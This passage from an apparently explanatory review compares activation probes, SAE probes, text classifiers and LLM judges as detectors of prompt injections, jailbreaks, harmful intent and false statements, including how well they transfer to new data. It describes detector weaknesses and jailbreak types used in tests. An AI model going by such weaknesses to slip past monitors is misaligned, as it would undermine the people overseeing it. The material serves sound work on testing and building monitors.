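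A fair test should also set its thresholds without using the held-out data. Fomin set the matched thresholds on the held-out benign data, which a company could not do for requests it has not yet received. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. The Gate AI evaluation, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes it, uses a better method. It fixes one threshold at a low false positive rate and tests whether it carries over using leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation.

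The judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. Fomin tried four prompts on a sample of about 10,000 indirect injections and benign texts:

| Judge prompt | Injections caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Gives three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

With the last prompt, the judge flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which makes that prompt unusable in practice. At the 3.5% false positive rate of the prompt with examples, the probe caught 68.2%, 22 points more than the judge. The probe's lead was much larger, at 58 points, in the main comparison, which used the default prompt. Fomin also says that a judge can't have an adjustable threshold, which is true of a written verdict but not of the graded scores that McKenzie and colleagues used.

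Even with the best of these prompts, the judge is at a disadvantage. It is a small model given at most three examples, while the probe was trained on roughly 90,000 to 105,000 labelled prompts, often including datasets much like the one left out. Fomin tested how much the related datasets help by leaving out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so much of the probe's accuracy there came from training on the related dataset. Accuracy on indirect injections hardly changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%.

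Fomin's comparison lacks a text classifier trained on the same 17 training sets as the probes. It also includes off-the-shelf text classifiers from ProtectAI and Deepset, but their developers fine-tuned them on other data. ProtectAI's detector caught 8.0% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of benign prompts, while Deepset's caught nearly all the injections but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. Off-the-shelf detectors can also have an unfair advantage, because their developers may have trained them on the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates such detectors and measures this overlap.

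Without that baseline, the study can show that cross-validation overstates probes' performance, but not whether activations generalize better or worse than text. A classifier trained on word counts or embeddings might also lose 8 points, or it might lose 20.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on the activations of seven embedding models to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used about 6,000 essays from nine collections in seven languages. The baseline was a decision-tree model that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The score measures agreement with the official grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

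On a random split, the probes averaged 0.587, which was 0.141 above the baseline of three crude measurements. With a whole collection left out of training, both methods got worse. The probes averaged 0.379, and their lead shrank to 0.043. Some of the drop may occur because collections assign grades differently. Leaving out a collection also often removes a whole language from training.

### How much the wording gives away

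A held-out dataset can share phrasing with the training data, and a probe may then transfer by recognising that phrasing. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measures this with a control that needs no language model. Garg trains ordinary classifiers on counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences in the probe's training data, picks the one that does best on held-out examples from the same source, and applies it unchanged to the target dataset. That classifier's score on the target dataset is the transfer floor.

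A probe has to beat the floor before its score is evidence of anything beyond wording. Garg expresses the result as a share of the available room:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach with the full input. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on a new dataset and the ceiling is 100%. If the floor is 50%, the probe covers 0.40/0.50 = 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling. If the floor is 88%, it covers only 0.02/0.12, or about 17%, and wording could explain nearly all of its accuracy.

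Garg applied the within-dataset version of this control to published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate. A baseline that used only the wording was 92% to 98% accurate, and each probe's score was within the margin of error of the baseline's. Language models generated the conversations by playing users with given attributes, so the attributes were visible in the text by design.

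The floor fell to between 76% and 90% when the wording classifier was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on those written by Llama-2-Chat, which suggests that some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote the text. Llama may still have an internal representation of its user, but these accuracies can't establish that it does. By contrast, some published truth probes transfer well between datasets where the floor is at chance.

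The ceiling matters because a shift can make the task itself harder. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, then probed them for the total precision of the evidence, which depends on a hidden variable. Under a shift that made the individual studies noisier, the probe's R², the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling, the best possible R², also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the shift and 82% after it, so the drop in R² does not show that the model stopped representing the total precision.

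Nobody can calculate the ceiling this way for real text. Garg sets it to 1 for most published language-model probes, which makes U approximate. The floor is a low estimate, since a stronger text classifier could raise it, so a probe that beats word counts might still lose to a fine-tuned classifier or an LLM judge. If a cue reverses between the datasets, the floor can drop well below chance, and Garg then compares the raw scores instead of calculating U.

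### A test on rewritten questions

Another way to remove familiar wording is to write new test questions. Shi (2026) did this in *Rule vs. Consequence* for probes that detect how someone poses a moral question. Some questions ask whether an action is acceptable given a stated rule, and others ask whether it is acceptable given its outcomes. The scenarios come from existing collections, but the questions come from templates.

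Shi first left out one source at a time from training. The probe, on layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, was at least 90% accurate on three of the four sources when they were left out. On the fourth, where both kinds of question begin with the same phrase, it was 51.7% accurate. This suggests that the templates helped the probe on the other three. Leaving out a source changed the scenarios but kept most of the phrasing.

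Shi therefore wrote 32 questions by hand with phrasings absent from the training data, and compared the probe with text-only methods on both test sets.

| Method | Accuracy, original templates | Accuracy, rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Counts that include word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Keyword matching | 0.879 | 0.750 |

The probe and both word-count classifiers had perfect scores on the old templates, but on the new questions they fell to chance or not far above it. Shi claims a gain of 0.156 for the probe over the stronger classifier, but that is the gain over the weaker one. The gain over the stronger one is 0.094, or three questions out of 32. The probe got 19 right, and random guessing would do at least that well nearly one time in five. The test therefore gives good reason to discount the perfect scores on the templates,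 but only weak evidence that the probe learned more than wording.

Keyword matching did best on the rewritten questions. It uses a hand-picked list of telltale expressions, and it is hard to write a question about rules or outcomes without using at least one. Shi acknowledges that the probe is not the strongest available classifier. The result is also a reason to be cautious about using word-count baselines as a floor, because a text-only method that draws on human knowledge can easily beat them.

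### Requirements for a fair comparison

- Hold out whole sources, remove copies that appear in both training and test data, and check that the test set is varied. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that one released set of jailbreaks repeated the same request with different suffixes, and built a replacement with 850 distinct requests.
- Compare detectors at the same FPR, measured on harmless texts that resemble the attacks.
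- Choose layers and thresholds without using the target data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) kept its out-of-distribution data out of feature design, training, model selection and threshold tuning.
- Train the probe and at least one text classifier on the same examples.
- Try several prompts for an LLM judge, choose among them on separate development data, and use a graded score.
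- Report a wording-only floor for every transfer.

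## Do sparse-autoencoder probes generalize better than ordinary linear probes?

In the comparisons published so far, probes on SAE latents usually do worse than dense probes on unfamiliar data, or about equally well. Several of the researchers who ran these comparisons had expected SAE probes to do better, for sensible reasons.

A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B, the model most of these studies use, has about 3,500 weights, so it can combine many faint cues that happen to predict the label in the training set, such as an urgent tone or the way a prompt ends. A k-sparse probe uses only a few latents. Suppose the SAE has one latent for weapons and another for secrecy, and "harmful" is a simple combination of such concepts. Then the latents that best predict the label should be the relevant ones, and the probe should leave out the faint cues. Someone can also read the descriptions of the latents and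 delete any that look irrelevant.

The weak point of sparse-autoencoder probes is the choice of latents, because selecting them by their class averages picks up a strong spurious cue as easily as the true signal. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent whose description mentions mathematical and programming notation, but which identified the topic of news articles with an AUROC of about 0.99 in three datasets. It was apparently responding to the length of the text, so even a probe that uses a single latent can rely entirely on a spurious cue.

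### More concepts than dimensions

There is also a geometric argument for SAE probes. A model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so that concepts have to share directions. This is called superposition. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y, and the model uses them for four topics, one at a time:

| Topic | x | y | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
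| Weapons | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Poisons | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Cooking | 0 | 1 | No |
| Sport | 0 | −1 | No |

A dense probe computes w₁x + w₂y + b and flags positive scores. To flag weapons and poisons, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and −w₁ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. To avoid flagging cooking and sport, it needs w₂ + b < 0 and −w₂ + b < 0, which gives b < 0. So no dense probe can classify all four topics correctly. An ideal SAE has a separate latent for each topic, because its function σ sets negative values to zero, and a probe that adds the weapons and poisons latents classifies all four correctly. In principle, an SAE probe can therefore learn rules that a dense probe can't.

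*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) treats the general case, writing the activation as h = Wz, where z lists how strongly each concept is present and W has one column per concept. If different values of z always give different activations, any rule that is linear in the concepts is also linear in h. This is no longer guaranteed when there are more concepts than dimensions, and linear probes can then fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In the paper's small example, the training data pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test data pair 1 with 3.

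SAEs didn't solve the problem because they failed to recover the concepts under superposition. An older method, sparse coding, did recover them. It has no encoder and instead runs a separate search for each activation to find the few concepts that best reproduce it. The geometric argument therefore holds for an ideal SAE, but actual SAEs may fall well short of that.

### A test on 113 datasets

The largest comparison is by Kantamneni and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from whether a text contains the phrase "living room" to whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They compared SAE probes with five classifiers trained on the same activations: dense logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

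The researchers wanted to know whether someone who already has these five methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. They call this design a "quiver of arrows".

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. A practitioner choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and get a test score 0.01 lower than with logistic regression. A study that picked the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would miss losses like this.

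With plenty of clean, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little from SAE probes in this setting, because encoding an activation loses information. They hoped SAE probes would do better where a good dense probe is hard to learn.

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
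|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | With and without SAE probes as an option | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | With and without SAE probes as an option | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Altered test prompts for eight tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

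Validation scores are misleading in the last two settings because the validation data has the same wrong labels as the training data or comes from the same source, so these settings needed a direct comparison.

SAE probes had a fair chance of being selected. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe.

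### A latent that doesn't know French

Covariate shift means the inputs change but the rule for labelling them doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues trained each probe on the original task and tested it on 300 altered examples. For two tasks, on grammar and logical entailment, they used existing test sets designed to be extreme. For three tasks about whether a phrase occurs in a text, they translated the text. For three tasks about historical figures, they changed the form of the names or substituted cartoon characters.

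They looked for the cause of the failures on three tasks where the SAE probe did badly. One possibility was that the probe used spurious latents. To test this, they took the eight latents that differed most between the classes, had one language model describe each of them, and had another, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance. They then dropped the latents that o1 ranked low. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC under shift by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. On the third task, recognising politicians, pruning didn't help. (The main text prints a gain of 0.077 there, but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists it as a failure.)

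These gains are small compared with the drop caused by the shift. Some of the latents for the "living room" task show why:

| Description of the latent | Rank by o1 | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, especially indoor spaces, and times | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms from computing and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
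| Laboratory equipment and materials | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The best latent responds to living rooms and isn't spurious, but its response depends on the language. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The table also suggests that descriptions are an unreliable guide for choosing latents, since the latent that o1 rated least relevant transferred slightly better than the one it rated most relevant. The researchers didn't investigate this further, but suspect either a poor description or a spurious cue in the French test set.

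The failure in French may have more to do with the SAE's training data than with sparsity. In an earlier analysis of eight shifted tasks, Kantamneni and Engels found that most differences between SAE and dense probes were within the margin of error, and that the SAE probes' clear losses came from the translated tasks. They attributed those losses to the SAEs' mostly English training data. Either kind of probe can fail when new data differ from the examples used to train it, but an SAE probe can also fail when the new data differ from the text used to train the SAE.

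*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, a 2026 study of a model that links images and text, found a similar problem with images. A general-purpose SAE became unreliable after the model was fine-tuned for images unlike the usual photographs. Reconstruction error rose, and task accuracy fell when the classifier used the reconstructions.

### From a positive post to a negative paper

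The earlier analysis, a 2024 blog post titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, was much more optimistic. Across more than 60 datasets and a range of training-set sizes, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, they did so on more than 40% of datasets.

Kantamneni and Engels later added a note to the post saying that their results had become substantially more negative. The change mainly concerns scarce data and noisy labels. They had found no advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes under distribution shift even in the original, more optimistic post.

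*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly produced promising results that disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. The researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more credible. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better in probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

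One result on label noise that favoured sparse-autoencoder probes partly held up. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences and compared it with the labels of CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. On the disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the language models most often. A 128-latent probe came second, considerably ahead of dense logistic regression.

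A probe with one latent can't easily fit wrong labels, so the hypothesis predicts this kind of benefit. But the three classifiers were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single latent must have done worse where the labels were right. The result also depends on the language models' grammar judgements being correct.

### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the test closest to the chatbot company's problem. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They used another 1,014 prompts for validation.

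The 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts came from other datasets, including AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Some harmful prompts also contained jailbreaks. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, including a role-play scene and a string of characters optimised to break models' safety training. Two others appeared only in the OOD set, and where jailbreaks differed in strength, the weaker ones went into training. A prompt with a jailbreak still counted as harmful even if the model obeyed it.

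The team also made difficult harmless prompts, for example by putting a harmful request inside a question about how many words the text contains. The OOD set had different wrappers, which asked the model to repeat the request in capital letters or find synonyms for its main words. A probe that only recognises dangerous vocabulary would wrongly flag these prompts.

| Probe | Familiar data | OOD data |
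|---|---|---|
| Dense | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC about 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Fails to fit the training set | Below the dense probe |
| Several SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Below the dense probe |
| Dense, on reconstructions by the original SAE | 0.0018 below the dense probe | 0.048 below |
| Dense, on reconstructions by an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0024 below the dense probe | 0.039 below |

The post is inconsistent about how many latents a sparse probe needs. According to its summary, a sparse probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set and performs distinctly worse than dense probes out of distribution. According to the results section, five or more latents largely close the gap, though a small one generally remains. Sparse probes clearly transfer worse here, but it is unclear by how much.

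The reconstructions are more informative because they change only the input to an ordinary dense probe, which gets ĥ, the SAE's rebuilt version of the activation, instead of h. The probe's losses therefore come from what the SAE leaves out, not from using too few latents. The loss is almost zero on familiar data but 16 to 27 times as large on new data. If these figures are in AUROC, like the dense probe's scores, the original SAE lowers the probe's score from 0.999 to about 0.95, which means it ranks one in twenty pairs of prompts wrongly instead of one in a thousand.

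According to the summary, fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and dense ones. On the reconstructions, it closed less than a fifth. The team tried several ways of fine-tuning and found little difference between them.

The dense probe's win is only limited evidence that it generalizes better than SAE probes, for two reasons. The dense probe scored 0.999, so SAE probes could at best have tied. The team had also used SAE latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as final brackets, and had removed those differences before training the probes. The dense probe might have transferred worse without this cleanup.

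Dense probes can also reveal such cues, though with more effort. Kantamneni and colleagues took a dense probe trained to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text, ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and found that it reacted mostly to punctuation. In the training data, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a period.

Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out results agree for Llama, where the dense probe also beat the SAE probe, but not for Gemma.

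Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for their result. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't produce a good sparse probe. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely, or missed some of them. It may also represent spurious cues just as well as the true signal, so that choosing a few latents doesn't favour the signal. They guess that the cause is a mixture of these.

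### Answerable questions

Dense probes don't always transfer as well as they did on harmful intent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. Their 2,000 training examples came from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, in which an unanswerable question asks for something the passage doesn't contain. Most of their SAE probes used a single latent, again from a Gemma 2 chat model.

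Answerability takes a different form in each test set. In one, the model has to compute n × t, but the prompt gives a value only for n. In another, the model has to give the age of an actor, who is either a celebrity or a made-up person with a common name. The other sets have short passages with SQuAD-style questions, or yes-or-no questions.

On SQuAD itself, the dense probe at layer 31 was about 90% accurate and the best latents about 80%. Elsewhere the results were erratic:

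- On the equations, the dense probe and several latents did well at layer 31, but much worse at layer 20.
- On the short passages, a few of the top latents matched the dense probe.
- On the yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.
- On the celebrities, the dense probe did badly, while a few latents did fairly well.

Neither type of probe generalizes better than the other. The celebrity result doesn't establish an advantage for SAE probes, because someone with only SQuAD data couldn't have known which of the top latents would transfer, and picking the best one afterwards uses the test data.

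When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with over 80% accuracy, but it wasn't one of those that had performed best on SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD could make transfer considerably worse.

The dense probes were unstable too. Ten of them, trained on different random samples of SQuAD, had very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Small differences in direction that have no effect on SQuAD can apparently matter a lot on other datasets. Part of the variation may also come from the threshold, since the study reports accuracy and not AUROC. Rewording the prompt around the SQuAD passages didn't affect either type of probe much, so a test that changed only the instructions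 would have made both look robust.

### Two favourable reports

The main result in favour of SAE probes comes from Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), which found that they had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. According to Heindrich and colleagues, these probes generalized well to prompts in other languages in some settings, but were brittle when the format of the data changed. The Anthropic study used a single synthetic dataset and, as Kantamneni and Engels point out, gives no margins of error for its out-of-distribution results. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

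The advantage may also depend on a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a prompt, which makes sense because it shows whether a concept came up anywhere in the text. For the dense baseline, they did the same to each entry of the raw activations. But single entries seldom mean anything, so their maxima summarize the text poorly.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much SAE probes gain from reading more than the last token. On their tasks, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. On a random sample of 60 tasks, taking maxima over tokens raised this to 19.6% while the baselines still read only the last token. When the baselines could use attention probes, the figure fell to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage of SAEs therefore came from reading more tokens.

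The other favourable report is about a personal-data detector that Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed with the Japanese firm Rakuten. Goodfire argues that earlier evaluations may have underestimated SAEs because they mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little distribution shift. This criticism is only partly fair, because Kantamneni and colleagues translated test sets and flipped up to half of the labels, and the DeepMind team held out datasets and jailbreaks. Neither study used data from a live product, though, so SAE probes could still succeed in one. Goodfire is reporting on its own product, and independent researchers would need to run the same comparison with strong dense and text-only baselines.

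### What do the negative results count against?

After its study, the DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, who co-authored *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to part of the team's reasoning in an exchange with Neel Nanda. Nanda co-authored both the DeepMind study and the one with 113 datasets.

Marks argues that sparse probing experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find a model's concepts. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly and completely into concepts that people understand, he argues, a sparse probe might not generalize much better than a dense one. He thinks the arguments that it would were never strong.

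Nanda replies that the probing results were only one reason he changed his mind. SAEs had also failed at other tasks, they had known defects such as missing concepts, and their few successes seemed niche. He would have accepted sparse probes that did slightly worse than dense ones, but he considers the gap on harmful intent large. He thinks it suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE is bad.

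Marks is right that the k-sparse probes' failure could come from either the SAE or the restriction to a few latents, and that the experiment can't separate the two. His objection is much weaker against the reconstruction test, which has no such restriction. A perfect SAE would lose nothing on that test, but the actual ones lost 0.039 to 0.048 on new data.

Another commenter on the DeepMind post argues that a model's own concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's. If the SAE finds a concept that matches the benchmark's "harmful intent" in most but not all cases, a probe that tracks it accurately will be marked wrong where the two differ. The commenter suggests testing SAEs on predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

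Marks thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues used this approach to remove a gender cue from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, without labelled data that isolated gender. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues is close to the test he wants, although a language model judged the latents instead of a person. The gains from pruning were at most 0.052.

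When a dense probe wins, Nanda counts the result against SAEs. Marks doesn't consider a dense probe interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and learn nothing from its direction, so he counts such a win against interpretability as a whole. Whether a probe counts as interpretability matters little to the chatbot company, which needs access to activations for either type. If it only wants a monitor, a dense probe is simpler and has usually transferred at least as well.

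### No comparison with text

The three studies, by Kantamneni, Smith, Heindrich and their colleagues, compare activation-based methods only with each other. None reports how a word-count classifier, a fine-tuned text classifier or an LLM judge performs on the same shifted data. Kantamneni and colleagues did use language models to judge the grammar of CoLA's sentences, but only to get correct labels.

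For some of the tasks, the missing baseline would be hard to beat. A text search can find "living room" in English without errors, and a dictionary would extend the search to French, where the best latent had an AUROC of 0.64.

It is harder to predict how black-box baselines would score on the harmful-intent test. Word counts should do poorly on harmful requests inside harmless questions, but an LLM judge could classify those questions as well as the dense probe on Gemma's activations. If a judge also scored 0.999, the probe's main advantage would be that it takes less compute. If the judge scored 0.95, the test would be good evidence that activations help under distribution shift.

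## Does a truth probe trained on one dataset work on another?

A truth probe separates true statements from false ones. Probes trained on simple factual statements often work on statements about quite different subjects. They can fail badly, and even give reversed answers, when the new statements contain "not" or take several steps to check, or when the model is telling users what they want to hear.

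Truth is a good property for testing activations because the wording of a statement is usually a weak clue to whether it is true. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia" have the same form. A classifier trained on word counts can't identify the true one unless its training set covered Paris, but the language model can because it learned geography during training.

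Azaria and Mitchell started this line of work with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained a small neural network on a model's activations to classify statements on several subjects as true or false. The classifier also worked on a subject left out of its training data, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Marks and Tegmark then used linear probes on short, unambiguous statements about cities, translations and numbers. Their difference-of-means probe, trained only on comparisons between numbers, was 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations.

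In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and tested the probes on negated statements. This simple change reduced accuracy by roughly 20%, according to Azizian and colleagues. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler suggested that this happens because a probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes two directions, one of which reverses when the sentence contains "not".

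### The negation failure, step by step

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with values made up for illustration. The general coordinate is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The polarity-sensitive coordinate is +2 for true affirmative statements and −2 for false ones, but −2 for true negated statements and +2 for false ones.

| Statement | True? | General | Polarity-sensitive | Score, affirmative training | Score, mixed training |
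|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | +1 | +2 | +5 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | +1 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative statements has weights proportional to (1, 2), so its score is general + 2 × polarity-sensitive. It classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones wrongly. The calculation is the same as for the reversed cue in the earlier worked example, so with the same noise the AUROC on negated statements would again be 0.03.

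Training on all four statements removes the problem. The polarity-sensitive coordinate averages zero within both the true statements and the false ones, so it drops out of the difference of means, leaving only the general coordinate.

More generally, let g be the strength of the general coordinate and s that of the polarity-sensitive one. For a probe trained on affirmative statements, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements is

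affirmative: 2(g² + s²)

negated: 2(g² − s²)

On negated statements, the probe gives reversed answers if s is larger than g, performs at chance if they are equal, and works, though less well, if g is larger.

In the table, the polarity-sensitive coordinate is +2 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", which suggests that it represents whether Paris and France belong together, regardless of the "not". A model could plausibly compute this before computing whether the whole sentence is true.

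### Is the layer or the model to blame?

Whether a truth probe works on another dataset can depend on the layer it was trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 statements about the locations of cities. The probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind, but those from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0 on negated statements. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

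Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.10. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained more. If the two directions are at right angles, these shares can stand in for s² and g² in the formulas above. The gap on negated statements at layer 7 is then (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or −0.58, times the gap on affirmative ones, and at layer 12 it is zero. These values are consistent with the reversal in early layers and the recovery in later ones.

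Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the pair of directions as a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the model instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. More capable models did better:

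| Model, with and without chat training | Layer | Topics on which probes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12 or 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 or 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 of 6, or 6 with chat training |

A probe passed if its AUROC was above 0.5, so one that barely beat guessing would count. Bao and colleagues tested one layer per model, and their layer for Llama-3.1-8B is close to the one where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so some of the failures might disappear a few layers later. Probes don't always transfer better on larger models. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on the negated versions, accuracy was 75% on Llama-2-13B but 37% on Llama-2-70B.

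Like negation, a change in the number of items or operations in a statement can hurt a probe's performance. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, against 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

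Harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute to these failures. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer the questions itself, and a probe can't detect an answer that the model never computed. But the 0.82 on lists of five shows that the model represents some of the answers, so the probe trained on shorter lists misses some of the information available in the activations.

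Even a change of instructions can affect a probe's accuracy. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers. But training with the question could improve transfer. Probes trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on affirmative, negated and combined statements about cities, and 1.0 when the question was included.

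### How much can wording explain?

Garg compared four of Marks and Tegmark's transfer results with a wording-only transfer floor. All the figures are accuracies, with 0.50 for guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
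| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows are strong evidence that the probes detect more than wording. The phrasing of a number comparison doesn't help a classifier judge a translation, yet the probes got nearly every translation right. In both cases the training data included opposites, either opposite comparisons or affirmative and negated sentences, so simple cues could cancel out.

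The bottom row shows what can happen without them. Within the "larger than" dataset, a classifier that uses only wording reaches 99% accuracy by learning which number words tend to come first in true statements. These cues all reverse in "smaller than" statements, so the wording classifier gets everything wrong. The 13B model's probe did almost as badly, at 0.07. The 70B model's probe scored 0.55, far above the wording classifier but close to guessing, so a probe can capture much more than wording and still be useless as a classifier.

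The floor for cities is 0.35 for a different reason: the decision-tree classifier that set it had memorised some city and country pairs from the affirmative dataset, and the negated dataset repeats every pair with the label flipped. A linear text classifier stayed near chance, at 0.47. The 13B model's probe clearly did better than either classifier, but the 70B model's did not.

As a related control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes on its activations for statements about classes of animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the real weights. So the probes depended on what the model had learned and could not extract the answer from the words alone.

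These controls rule out only a weak competitor. An LLM judge is a stronger one because it can also check claims about where Paris is, and it can interpret "not" without training on negated sentences.

### Correct answers instead of true statements

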